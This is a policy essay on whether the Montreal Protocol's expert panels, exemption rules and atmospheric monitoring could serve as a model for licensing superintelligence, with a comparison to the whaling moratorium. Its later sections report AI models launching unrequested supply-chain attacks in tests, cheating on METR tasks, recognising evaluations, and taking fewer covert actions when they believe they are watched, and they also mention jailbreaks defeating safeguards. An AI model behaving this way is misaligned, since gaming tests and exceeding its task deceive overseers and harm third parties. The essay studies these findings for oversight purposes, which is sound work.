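Academic researchers and campaigners would bring different interests, but most of them have less access to the most advanced models. Academia is not fully separate from the industry either. Rishi Bommasani, in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, acknowledges that AI companies have a large presence at the NeurIPS conference, help lead it and are important to its funding. He thinks the organisers could manage this as they manage conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That comparison is not very reassuring, because an editor can usually replace a reviewer who has a conflict, but few people outside the leading companies have trained one of the most advanced models.

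TEAP's own rules would have mixed effects on an AI panel.

| TEAP rule | Likely effect on an AI panel |
| --- | --- |
| About half of members come from developing countries | The panel would include more countries, but the Protocol counts China as a developing country, so the rule would not guarantee places for countries without leading AI companies |
| Members declare jobs and shareholdings every year | Governments would know which members hold shares in AI companies, including former employees |
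| Members who withhold details of their interests stay out of related topics | Company researchers who could not disclose what they were working on would often have to stay out |
| A strong opinion is not a conflict | People who expect superintelligence to be disastrous could serve alongside people who think such fears are exaggerated |
| Recusal takes three-quarters of the other members | A little over a quarter of the panel could protect a colleague with ties to an applicant |

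The rule on opinions seems worth copying. Almost everyone who knows enough to judge superintelligence already has a view on its dangers, and without the rule each side would try to remove the other's experts. The recusal threshold, however, seems much too high for an AI panel, where many members could have ties to the same few companies. TEAP's members come from several industries, so usually only a small minority have a stake in any one decision.

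A panel can use company experts without letting them write its advice. Martin Pigeon points out in an opinion piece in Chemistry World that the European Food Safety Authority can call "hearing experts", who contribute specialist knowledge but do not help draft its panels' opinions. TEAP's provision for questioning recused members works in much the same way. Pigeon also cites research showing that financial conflicts tend to bias studies and reviews. On an AI panel, a developer's engineers could explain their tests and answer questions, while people with no current stake in any developer wrote the findings.

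### How AI companies judge their own models

Leading AI companies already make judgements that resemble safety findings, but about their own products. A company publishes a framework that defines dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. It tests a new model, decides whether the model has reached any of those levels, and usually explains the result in a system card, a report published with the model.

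Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, shows how much discretion this involves. The company found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups trying to cause harm, but concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both findings may be correct, since helping a capable group is different from enabling a new kind of weapon. But Anthropic set the threshold, interpreted the evidence, and had a commercial interest in the result.

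Companies sometimes judge against their own immediate interest. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cyber capability as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the higher "Critical" level, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with restrictions on its cyber capabilities. OpenAI itself had defined the danger, found that its model met the definition and decided which safeguards were sufficient.

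A company can also change what its own findings require it to do. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. An applicant for an ozone exemption also supplies most of the evidence, but it cannot rewrite the essential-use test or grant its own request.

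### Evaluators, auditors and government institutes

Government institutes are the closest thing AI has to public experts with access to the leading models. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) without being asked to, against targets outside its assigned task. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. The Next Web reported these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

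The institute's staff have no products to sell, and their government can publish results a company might prefer to keep private. But the institute cannot block a release, and it relies on companies to provide their models. A treaty could give such institutes a right to access models and let their staff serve on a panel as individuals, as the US Environmental Protection Agency's employee does on TEAP. Some governments want their AI companies to succeed, so a panel would need experts from several countries to prevent one institute from deciding the result.

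On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators be placed inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see training and internal use as well as the finished model, so the companies would know less that the evaluators did not. The evaluators' independence would depend on who chose and paid them, and on whether they could report a problem without the company's permission. TEAP's members do not need an applicant's approval before they advise the parties, even if another company pays their salary.

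The White House accord of 29 September, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, goes further on paper. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press and Forbes, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor can usefully check whether a company followed its own controls, but those controls could be inadequate, and judging that takes a standard the company did not write.

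Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported. A government office could eventually give the auditors some authority, especially if the companies had to report to it. But it would be an American office overseeing mostly American companies, so other governments would have little reason to accept its judgment that one of those companies could safely build a superintelligence.

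## Need, safety, and the difference between an exemption and lifting a ban

An AI evaluator tries to find out what a model might do and whether its developer could stop it. TEAP's members already know what the chemical does, and they examine whether the applicant could manage without it. The fifth premise is that permission to build superintelligence needs the kind of judgement the parties make on exemptions. Whether it holds depends on how much this difference matters.

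### Two tests that can disagree

A necessity test establishes whether a use is needed and lacks substitutes, while a safety finding is a judgement that an activity will not cause unacceptable harm. Decision IV/25, which contains the four conditions for essential uses, is a necessity test. The text published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat requires substitutes to be "acceptable from the standpoint of environment and health", but does not apply that standard to the exempted substance. CFCs would have failed it, and the parties would have had no exemptions to grant.

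The scientific condition in the Statement on Superintelligence requires a finding of safety. In Hardin's press release, Yoshua Bengio sets a particularly high standard, calling for AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through accidental design flaws or malicious use. Some signatories, including the actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, also say in the release that superintelligence is unnecessary. But the Statement's operative sentence has no condition about need, so an unnecessary superintelligence could be built once scientists and the public were satisfied.

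The two tests can therefore give opposite results. A superintelligence that nearly every scientist considered safe would fail the essential-use test if ordinary software could do the same job, while one that nobody understood could pass if the job was important enough and nothing else could do it.

A defender of the ozone model might object that regulators rarely assess safety separately from need. Drug regulators accept worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill, because the patients have more to gain. If the aim is to reduce the risk from superintelligence to an acceptable level, as Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it should be, a panel would have to consider what people could gain by taking the risk.

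A drug regulator has trial data on side effects to compare with a drug's benefits. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did not need a new study of the harm for each exemption, because atmospheric scientists had already estimated it and a tonne of a given CFC did about the same damage whoever released it. Nobody has a comparable estimate for superintelligence, so a panel that examined only the need for it would have no estimate of the harm to compare with the benefits.

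### A hypothetical application

Suppose the drafters of a superintelligence treaty copied Decision IV/25 and replaced "controlled substance" with "superintelligence". Suppose a government then nominated a company that wanted to build a superintelligence to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

The company would easily meet the condition on need. Alzheimer's affects tens of millions of people, and a cure is plainly necessary for health.

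The condition on substitutes would be more useful, because the company would have to list the narrower AI tools it had tried and explain why each had failed. Many of the Statement's signatories expect such tools to be enough. In Hardin's release, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants rapid development of AI that helps to cure diseases, but not of autonomous machines smarter than humans. Narrow tools already do parts of this work. Biologists widely use AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and it cannot plan a cyberattack. But finding a cure takes much more than knowing a protein's shape, so the signatories' view that narrow tools will be enough is still a forecast.

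The wording would help the applicant, because only an available substitute would rule out an exemption, and if any available tool could cure Alzheimer's, someone would presumably have used it by now. The panel would have to decide whether to count a cure that narrow AI might deliver in 15 years. TEAP had an easier task with inhalers, because it could follow CFC-free products through regulatory approval and estimate when they would reach patients.

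Nobody would know whether superintelligence could cure the disease either. Decision IV/25 doesn't require a use to be effective, and it hardly needed to, because CFC inhalers and halon extinguishers worked. An AI company would be asking for permission based on a benefit nobody had yet observed. A panel could reasonably demand evidence of that benefit, but it would have to add the requirement itself.

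The third condition requires users to take all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and any emissions. An AI panel could interpret emissions as leaks, such as theft of the model or actions it took outside the laboratory, which would bring containment into the review. The requirement would be weak, however, because a company that took every precaution it could afford would pass even if those precautions were inadequate.

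The condition on existing stocks would not affect the first applicant, since no superintelligence would exist yet. A later applicant would have to show that it could not do its research on an existing system, much as halon users had to look for stored halon before asking for new production. That might keep the number of superintelligences low.

The company would also have to state a quantity in its application, and it is hard to see what the number would measure. An inhaler maker with 200 tonnes of CFCs cannot turn them into 2,000, but a company that asks for one AI system can run as many copies as it has computers for.

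The permit could not restrict the system to Alzheimer's research the way an exemption restricts CFCs to inhalers. A superintelligence, by definition, outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, so a company permitted to build one for a single purpose would own a system capable of all the others. The permit's conditions could forbid those other uses, but those conditions would work only if the company could control the system.

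The four conditions do not cover control, so the company could meet all of them without showing that anyone could correct the system or switch it off. Its case would be strongest when the disease was terrible and the alternatives were hopeless, but neither fact is evidence that the system would be safe.

A necessity test could still usefully supplement a safety finding. If narrow AI could do the job, the panel could refuse the application without settling the much harder question of whether the proposed system could be controlled. This would make the ban stricter than the one the signatories propose, because even a safe superintelligence would be prohibited unless it was needed.

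### What a wrong approval would cost

The necessity test suited CFCs partly because no single mistake could do much damage. The parties' CFC exemptions for 2014 came to 532 tonnes, whereas world production peaked in the late 1980s at more than a million tonnes a year. Even if every 2014 exemption had been a mistake, the parties would have allowed only about 0.05 per cent of peak annual production, or less than five hours' worth.

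The same is true of all the CFC exemptions together. From 1996 to 2015 they totaled about 101,000 tonnes, roughly a tenth of one peak year. The panels estimated in 1989 that a year of CFC emissions delayed the return to earlier chlorine levels by about five years. If the delay is proportional to the tonnage, the 2014 exemptions added about a day, and all 20 years of exemptions added about six months. These figures are rough, but the conclusion would hold even if they were off by several times.

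A wrong refusal could hurt people sooner, so the parties had good reason to approve doubtful cases such as Russia's inhalers.

For superintelligence, the harm from a wrong approval has no such limit. Hardin's release lists human extinction among the possible harms. A wrong refusal would also do harm, because people would die of diseases that the system might have cured.

A panel would need to compare the lives a system could save with the added risk that everyone dies. Suppose that Alzheimer's kills a million people a year and that a superintelligence would bring a cure ten years earlier, saving ten million lives. That is 0.12 per cent of the about 8.2 billion people alive, so if building the system raised the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.12 percentage points, the expected deaths would exceed the lives saved.

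A more ambitious application would justify a greater risk. If the system could prevent every death in the world for ten years, roughly 620 million, the break-even risk would rise to between 7 and 8 per cent. The calculation counts only people alive now, and anyone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk.

The right decision depends on whether the added risk is nearer to 0.01 per cent or 10 per cent, and experts disagree by at least that much. A necessity test would not require the panel to estimate that risk. The panel could establish that the disease was serious and the substitutes poor, and still not know whether approval would save more people than it killed.

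### Whether a permit could come in stages

Supporters of the ozone model could reply that nobody has to approve a superintelligence all at once. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a treaty that limits the computing power used to train a model and then raises the limit in gradual steps. Finke calls the requirement for each step a relaxation condition and the requirement for ending the agreement a termination condition. Under such a treaty, a developer would be allowed a small increase in computing power, with a review before the next increase.

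Staging would let evaluators study each generation of models before anyone trained a more powerful one, and mistakes in the early stages would probably do limited harm. Models near the limit that Scher and colleagues propose already exist, so a panel would have some experience to start from.

However, computing power is a poor measure of the dose. A tonne of a given CFC can destroy about as much ozone now as it could in 1990, but the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model each year because developers find better algorithms and training data. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving even under a limit below what developers commonly use today. A stage that was safe when the panel approved it could therefore become unsafe a few years later without anyone exceeding the limit.

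The panel could set the stages by capability instead, for example by forbidding any system that can copy itself and survive without human help. Finke thinks this could tie the restrictions more directly to the danger. But nobody has yet defined levels of capability in a way that developers couldn't get around, and governments might disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict.

Passing a test at one stage may also prove less than it seems to. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output. They succeeded on many of the ten test cases, but no tester succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated the protections on every case within five days. A panel that relied on the first trial would have overestimated the safeguards.

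Even with a perfect measure of capability, evidence from the early stages might not apply to the last one. Observing a model that cannot yet escape supervision provides little evidence of how a model able to escape would behave. If nobody knows in advance which increase in capability will produce a superintelligence, the panel has to treat every increase above some level as one that might.

Staged permission is still better than one large permit. But at each stage the panel would have to judge whether the next system would be safe, and TEAP's long experience in deciding whether a company needs 75 tonnes or 100 would not help much. The fifth premise fails as it stands because permission to build superintelligence depends mainly on a safety finding, which the ozone experts do not make when they review exemptions.

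### Exempting a use, adjusting a limit and lifting a ban

The Statement's signatories want conditions for ending a prohibition, so an exemption would also be the wrong legal act, because it leaves the prohibition in force and excuses one applicant from it. The Montreal Protocol has separate procedures for exempting a use, changing a limit and removing a substance from control.

| | Exemption | Adjustment | Removal from the list of controlled substances |
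| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect | One party may produce or import a stated amount | The limit changes for every party already bound by it | The treaty no longer limits the substance |
| Duration | Usually one or two years | Until the parties adjust the limit again | Indefinite |
| Procedure | Decision of the Meeting of the Parties | Consensus or, as a last resort, a vote needing a double majority | Amendment, which countries have to ratify |
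| Use so far | Every year for about three decades | Nearly always to tighten a limit | Never |

Article 2, paragraph 10 of the treaty's current text (*1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1987) lets the parties add substances to the annexes or remove them, on the basis of the Article 6 assessments. The negotiators thus provided for a scientific review that could end a ban.

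The parties have never used it that way. UNEP's *Amendments* lists five, from London in 1990 to Kigali in 2016, all of which added chemicals or obligations. No panel has ever reported that a controlled substance is harmless after all, so this record is not evidence that governments would be reluctant to lift a ban. The situation that the Statement's signatories describe has not arisen under the ozone treaty.

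For chemicals, exempting a use has a much smaller effect than lifting a ban. Exemptions let industry make 532 tonnes of CFCs in 2014, while lifting the ban could have let production return to a million tonnes a year. For superintelligence, an exemption might have much the same effect as lifting the ban, because a single unsafe system could harm people in every country, and other developers could steal or copy it. One nomination, reviewed over a few months, could then give a government most of what it would gain if the ban were lifted. Drafters would be unwise to make an exemption easier to get than an end to the ban, and might do better to allow no exemptions for superintelligence itself.

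The 2018 decision on HCFCs is the clearest case of an adjustment that loosened a limit. Industrialised countries already had an annual allowance of 0.5 per cent of their baseline from 2020 until 2030, but they could use it only to service existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment.

The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), the official notice to governments, sets out two changes. The first lets countries also use the allowance for servicing existing fire-protection equipment, for solvents in making rocket engines, and for medical sprays that treat burns. The second lets the parties grant essential-use exemptions for HCFCs, which the article on HCFCs had not previously included. Developing countries will get the same flexibility when their phase-out date arrives in 2030.

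The allowance stayed at 0.5 per cent, so the longer list of uses did not increase the total. The exemption clause could increase the total, but only if the parties approve a nomination. Some companies did gain from the decision. The EPA said that parts of its rule for 2020 to 2029 "relieve a restriction" because they allowed companies to import HCFC-123 to service older fire-suppression equipment.

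The parties loosened the limit because some users still needed HCFCs, and nobody claimed that the chemicals had turned out to be safer. According to UNEP's *Decision XXX/2*, TEAP had reported earlier in 2018 that laboratories, fire-protection equipment and a few niche applications would still need HCFCs after 2020. The parties also encouraged the development of alternatives so that the rocket and burn-treatment uses could end, and asked TEAP to report on supplies and substitutes in 2023 and 2027. They had promised in 2007 to consider exemptions by 2015, so this small change came three years late.

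### A ban on whaling that was meant to await science

The ozone record cannot show what governments do when scientists report that the original reason for a ban no longer applies. Finke searched arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, and found none that specifies when the whole agreement should end. The moratorium on commercial whaling, which Finke's survey did not cover, comes closer to doing so, because the governments that adopted it promised to review it on scientific grounds.

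The International Whaling Commission consists of the governments that have joined the 1946 whaling convention. They set catch limits in a binding annex called the Schedule, and changing it takes three-quarters of the votes. In 1982 they set all commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The provision, which the California Coastal Commission (2010) reproduces, required them to keep the ban under review "based upon the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

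Scientific uncertainty was only part of the reason for the ban. The International Whaling Commission's own history of the decision, *The 'moratorium'*, explains that members had struggled to agree on catch limits because they lacked the data for the method then in use. It adds that governments differed on whether whaling was acceptable at all. More data could resolve only the disagreement over catch limits.

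Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged objections that exempted them from the ban, although Japan later withdrew its objection. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) records that Norway still relies on its objection.

The Commission's scientific committee spent more than eight years on a better method of setting catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. According to the Independent's 1993 article *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, whalers could take nothing from a population that had fallen below 54 per cent of its size before hunting began. For larger populations, quotas would be low enough to let numbers climb above 70 per cent of that size. The committee's roughly 100 members supported the procedure unanimously.

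At its meeting in Kyoto in May 1993, the Commission declined to adopt it. The British scientist Philip Hammond resigned as the committee's chair. He told the newspaper that the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political", and complained in his letter that the Commission had treated the committee's unanimous advice "with contempt".

Hammond had a strong case, but he acknowledged that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium. Governments still had to settle whether whalers could kill whales humanely and how observers would check that fleets kept to their quotas. A reader's letter in reply, *Politics and science in the whaling debate* in The Independent, argued that the evidence for sustainable whaling came from computer simulations and that nobody outside the committee had yet confirmed it.

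The scientific objection did not last long. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) notes the committee's view that it had dealt with all the concerns arising from an outside review. The Commission accepted the procedure as completing the "main scientific component" of a system for managing whaling. But it confirmed that the moratorium remained in force and nobody should use the procedure until governments had agreed on the rest of the system, including inspection.

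The demand for inspection was reasonable, because the Commission had just learned that the Soviet Union had concealed large numbers of catches, including blue, humpback and right whales. A method of calculating safe limits is of little use if whalers lie about how many whales they kill. Similarly, scientists could agree on how to build a superintelligence safely, but governments might have no way to check that a developer was following the method.

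Over the next 12 years, the Commission's working groups discussed observers, satellite tracking of ships, DNA registers of whale meat, animal welfare and who would pay. In 2004 the Commission's chair proposed a compromise in which whaling would resume, but only in national waters for an initial period, such as five years. According to the International Whaling Commission, some governments thought the safeguards inadequate. There was also concern about linking agreement on the system to ending the moratorium.

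In 2005 Japan proposed a system that would have lifted the ban. It received 23 votes in favour and 29 against, with 5 abstentions. It needed 39 of the 52 votes cast for or against. A year later, the working group reported that the talks were at an impasse.

At its 2018 meeting in Brazil, the Commission rejected another Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling. IISD reported that the Commission also adopted a declaration there reaffirming the importance of keeping the moratorium. Japan announced its withdrawal that December, left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Antigua and Barbuda and several other island states tried to reopen the question at the Commission's 2026 meeting, but *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that their draft resolution was no longer under consideration by the last day. The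 ban has been in force for 40 years.

### When experts are satisfied and governments are not

Hammond's explanation, that politics overrode science, is only partly right. The 1982 text committed governments to an assessment and to considering other limits, but not to adopting any. The scientists found that they could calculate safe catches, not that everything else needed for safe whaling was in place, and the Commission had good grounds for wanting inspectors as well.

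By 2005, however, inspection no longer seems enough to explain the ban. Some governments would probably have kept it even with an excellent inspection system, because they and their voters thought it wrong to kill whales for profit. They did not have to admit this while other conditions were still under discussion. Opponents of whaling also needed just over a quarter of the votes to preserve the ban.

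Governments could treat an expert finding on superintelligence in the same way. Finke says they might disagree with a council of experts because they weigh the risks differently, for instance by caring more about mass unemployment, or because they are more or less cautious overall. A country whose companies had fallen behind would have another reason to find the evidence insufficient, since the ban would be holding back their competitors.

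The Statement's second condition, strong public support, might make such refusals more honest. Governments that opposed whaling on principle had to argue within a moratorium text that referred only to scientific advice and whale stocks. If a superintelligence treaty made public consent a separate condition, a government could accept the scientists' finding and still vote against lifting the ban because its citizens did not want superintelligence. Scientists would then be less likely to feel that their work had been wasted. Hammond felt the Commission had wasted his, and he was no longer willing to spend more than a third of his working time on the committee, as he had that year.

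A treaty that allows such refusals still has to keep its members. The whaling moratorium survived Japan's departure fairly well, partly because Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left and each whale it caught elsewhere did only limited damage to the stocks. A superintelligence treaty might not survive the loss of one leading AI country, because that country could build superintelligence alone. Its government would also have an unusually good excuse for leaving if the treaty's own experts had just found that superintelligence could be safe.

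## How mistakes come to light

Members of a treaty also need a way to find out when they have made a mistake or somebody has broken the rules, and the Montreal Protocol has an unusually good one. CFCs last for decades and winds mix them through the whole atmosphere, so scientists at a few remote stations can work out how much the world is emitting without relying on what governments report. That is how they discovered in the 2010s that somebody was still making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, years after the worldwide ban.

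### Working out emissions from the air

The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere changes each year by what people emit minus what sunlight destroys in the stratosphere. In 2016 the air held about 230 parts per trillion, or roughly 5.3 million tonnes. If the gas lasts 57.5 years on average, sunlight destroys about 92,000 tonnes a year. But the total was falling by only about 23,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have replaced the other 69,000. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used the same lifetime in a fuller model and estimated emissions of 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016.

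Most of those emissions were legal. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11*, old foam and cooling equipment still contain about 1.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 made before the ban, and it leaks out slowly. Scientists call this store the bank. They do not know exactly how long CFC-11 lasts in the atmosphere, but an error in that lifetime shifts every year's emissions estimate by a similar amount, so they can measure a change in emissions more reliably than the level.

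The measurements can test the ban as a whole, but they can't be used to check a single exemption. The parties allowed 532 tonnes of CFCs in 2014, far less than the 3,000-tonne margin of error on the estimate for CFC-11 alone. An air sample also cannot show whether Russia's aerospace industry needed its solvent. If the parties misjudged an applicant's need or the available substitutes, they could find out only from TEAP's later reviews, which relied mostly on information from the applicants.

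### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Governments had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, and the ban for developing countries took effect in 2010, so its atmospheric concentration should have kept falling at least as fast as before. Instead, Montzka and colleagues found that the decline slowed by about half after 2012, from 2.1 parts per trillion a year to 1.0. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000.

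The decline could also have slowed because the atmosphere was destroying less CFC-11, for instance if the winds that carry it to the stratosphere had changed. But two further pieces of evidence suggested new emissions. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50 per cent, which suggests a northern source. And at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with industrial pollutants from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2013.

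The team then ran atmospheric models with the winds of those years. Changes in the winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase, but could not explain all of it.

The researchers also considered whether the bank was leaking faster. Its annual release rate would have had to double in 15 years, which they thought improbable. If demolished buildings were the source, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, where most of the early use was, but American emissions had fallen. That left new production, which no government had reported, as the most likely source.

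Locating the source of the new CFC-11 emissions required monitoring stations closer to it. "The further you get from the source, the more diffuse the signal becomes," the atmospheric scientist Matthew Rigby told Eos. His team used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and ran models backwards to see where the polluted air had come from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. It found no significant increase in any other region with suitable data. Many regions had no suitable data, so nobody could say where the rest of the rise came from.

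Neither study could identify a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that its investigators had exposed widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers in China (EIA, 2021). The two kinds of evidence were stronger together because the investigators could show who was using the gas but needed the atmospheric studies to measure the total.

By 2019, CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to their level before the rise. The Scientific Assessment Panel's *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) sets out the evidence.

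| Quantity | Estimate in tonnes of CFC-11 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in global emissions, 2002–2012 to 2014–2016 | 13,000 ± 5,000 a year | Montzka and colleagues |
| Rise in eastern China, 2008–2012 to 2014–2017 | 7,000 ± 3,000 a year | Rigby and colleagues |
| Fall in global emissions, 2018 to 2019 | 18,000 ± 6,000 a year | Chipperfield and colleagues |
| Fall in eastern China, 2014–2017 to 2019 | 10,000 ± 3,000 a year | Chipperfield and colleagues |
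| Total unexpected emissions, 2012 to 2019 | 120,000 to 440,000 | Chipperfield and colleagues |
| Total undisclosed production, 2007 to 2019 | 320,000 to 700,000 | Ozone Secretariat |

The last row, which is TEAP's estimate, shows how small the exemptions were by comparison. All the CFC exemptions from 1996 to 2015 came to about 101,000 tonnes. While the parties were negotiating with Russia over whether to allow it 75 or 100 tonnes of solvent, unauthorized production of CFC-11 was probably at least 40,000 tonnes a year.

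### How long the discovery took

Global CFC-11 emissions began to rise in 2013, and the public heard about it five years later, in May 2018. If TEAP is right that the undisclosed production started around 2007, the public learned of it about 11 years after it began. TEAP thinks most of the gas went into insulating foam, which releases only part of it during manufacture and holds the rest for decades, so emissions rose later and by less than production did.

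Scientists had expected the decline in CFC-11 to speed up after 2002 as the bank emptied. It did not, which was an earlier hint, but estimates of the bank were too rough for anyone to conclude much from that. Even for 2018, one analysis put the bank anywhere between 900,000 and 2.3 million tonnes. In 2016 researchers were discussing the uneven decline at scientific meetings but were still unsure whether emissions or winds had caused it.

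Once the result was public, the parties moved quickly for a treaty. Their working group met that July, and IISD reported that delegates agreed to "definitively quantify, locate and halt these emissions". In November 2018 the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3* asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for a report on the emissions and TEAP for one on their possible sources. It also asked all parties to enforce the phase-out and to tell the Secretariat about any breaches that might have contributed to the emissions.

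A year later, the parties went a little further in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*. A party that learned it had exceeded its CFC-11 limit was to explain the circumstances "without undue delay". The Scientific Assessment Panel was to look for gaps in monitoring and ways to tell governments about early signs of unexpected emissions before scientists had reached a conclusion. The decision does not name any country or impose a penalty.

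China tightened its regulations and enforcement and introduced laboratory methods for detecting CFC-11 in products. Emissions fell, although Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production in 2018 and 2019, much less than the atmospheric measurements implied.

Exposure and enforcement probably explain much of that fall, but perhaps not its beginning. Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, fell around 2017. Some producers may therefore have cut back before the discovery became public.

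The damage was small. The panel estimated that the extra emissions would delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over the Antarctic. This estimate assumes that production has stopped. Foam already made with the chemical will continue to leak it.

### HFC-23 and the gaps between stations

A similar discrepancy is still unresolved. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and chemical ingredient. HFC-23 does not harm the ozone layer, but the 2016 Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy it as far as practicable.

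Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, which they can destroy instead of releasing. China and India, thought to be the main emitters, had programmes to destroy it by 2015, and scientists expected global emissions to fall by nearly 90 per cent within two years. In 2020 Kieran Stanley and colleagues reported in Nature Communications that, according to atmospheric measurements, emissions had instead reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018. Either factories were destroying less HFC-23 than governments reported, or someone was making HCFC-22 without reporting it.

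The parties asked for more monitoring and research on HFC-23 in 2024 and for further analysis in 2025. The gap was still a concern when they met in Kigali in November 2026 (KT Press, 2026), and a group of civil society organisations asked them to improve monitoring and reporting of the gas (KBC, 2026). Atmospheric measurements are therefore good evidence that governments' reports contain an error, but they don't always show where it is. Scientists traced a large share of the extra CFC-11 to one region within about a year of its discovery, but the HFC-23 gap is still unresolved after six years.

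More monitoring stations would help. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that, at the working group in July 2026, experts presented ten possible sites in southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and central South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had offered to host stations, the Multilateral Fund had agreed to pay for pilot projects, and the EU was raising €4.5 million. TEAP's fire-suppression committee told delegates that better regional monitoring would also let it pinpoint halon sources.

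Some governments are wary of this monitoring. Saudi Arabia and India insisted that stations were voluntary and would not be used for policing. Iran asked whether neighbouring countries within a station's range would also have to agree to the station. Requiring their agreement would make monitoring much less useful, because the stations in South Korea and Japan were able to measure air from China without China's permission.

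### Metering computing power and testing for safety

AI development releases nothing that observers everywhere can detect, as they can CFC-11. Computing power is probably the closest substitute, because training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow at most 10²⁴ operations for one model. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about a month to perform that many. Inspectors could estimate the number of operations from a data centre's records, but the owner would have to let them in.

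A treaty's members could use a meter of this kind to learn how much training had taken place, but not whether the resulting model was safe, because two models trained with the same computing power can behave quite differently. Evaluators therefore infer safety from tests, and a model can affect the result of a test in ways that a gas cannot.

An AI model can distort its test results by cheating. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimate depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

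Counting a cheated task as a failure makes a model look less capable than counting it as a success. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task but may well have been able to. METR's highest estimate is more than 20 times its lowest, whereas Montzka and colleagues thought their figure for the rise in CFC-11 might be too high by a factor of two. METR did not treat its June figures as robust, and it had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

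Time horizons measure capability, which is usually easier to test than safety. A model may also recognise a safety test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people did better when the transcript showed an AI agent carrying out a task than when it showed a chat.

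*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence that recognising a test changes what a model does. The researchers looked for covert actions, such as withholding information or breaking a rule, in 26 kinds of test. Anti-scheming training cut the rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it thought it was being tested and more if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model thought it was being tested.

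Both studies used models from 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Newer models probably recognise tests at least as well, so evaluators should be more cautious about a good result than the 2025 figures alone would warrant.

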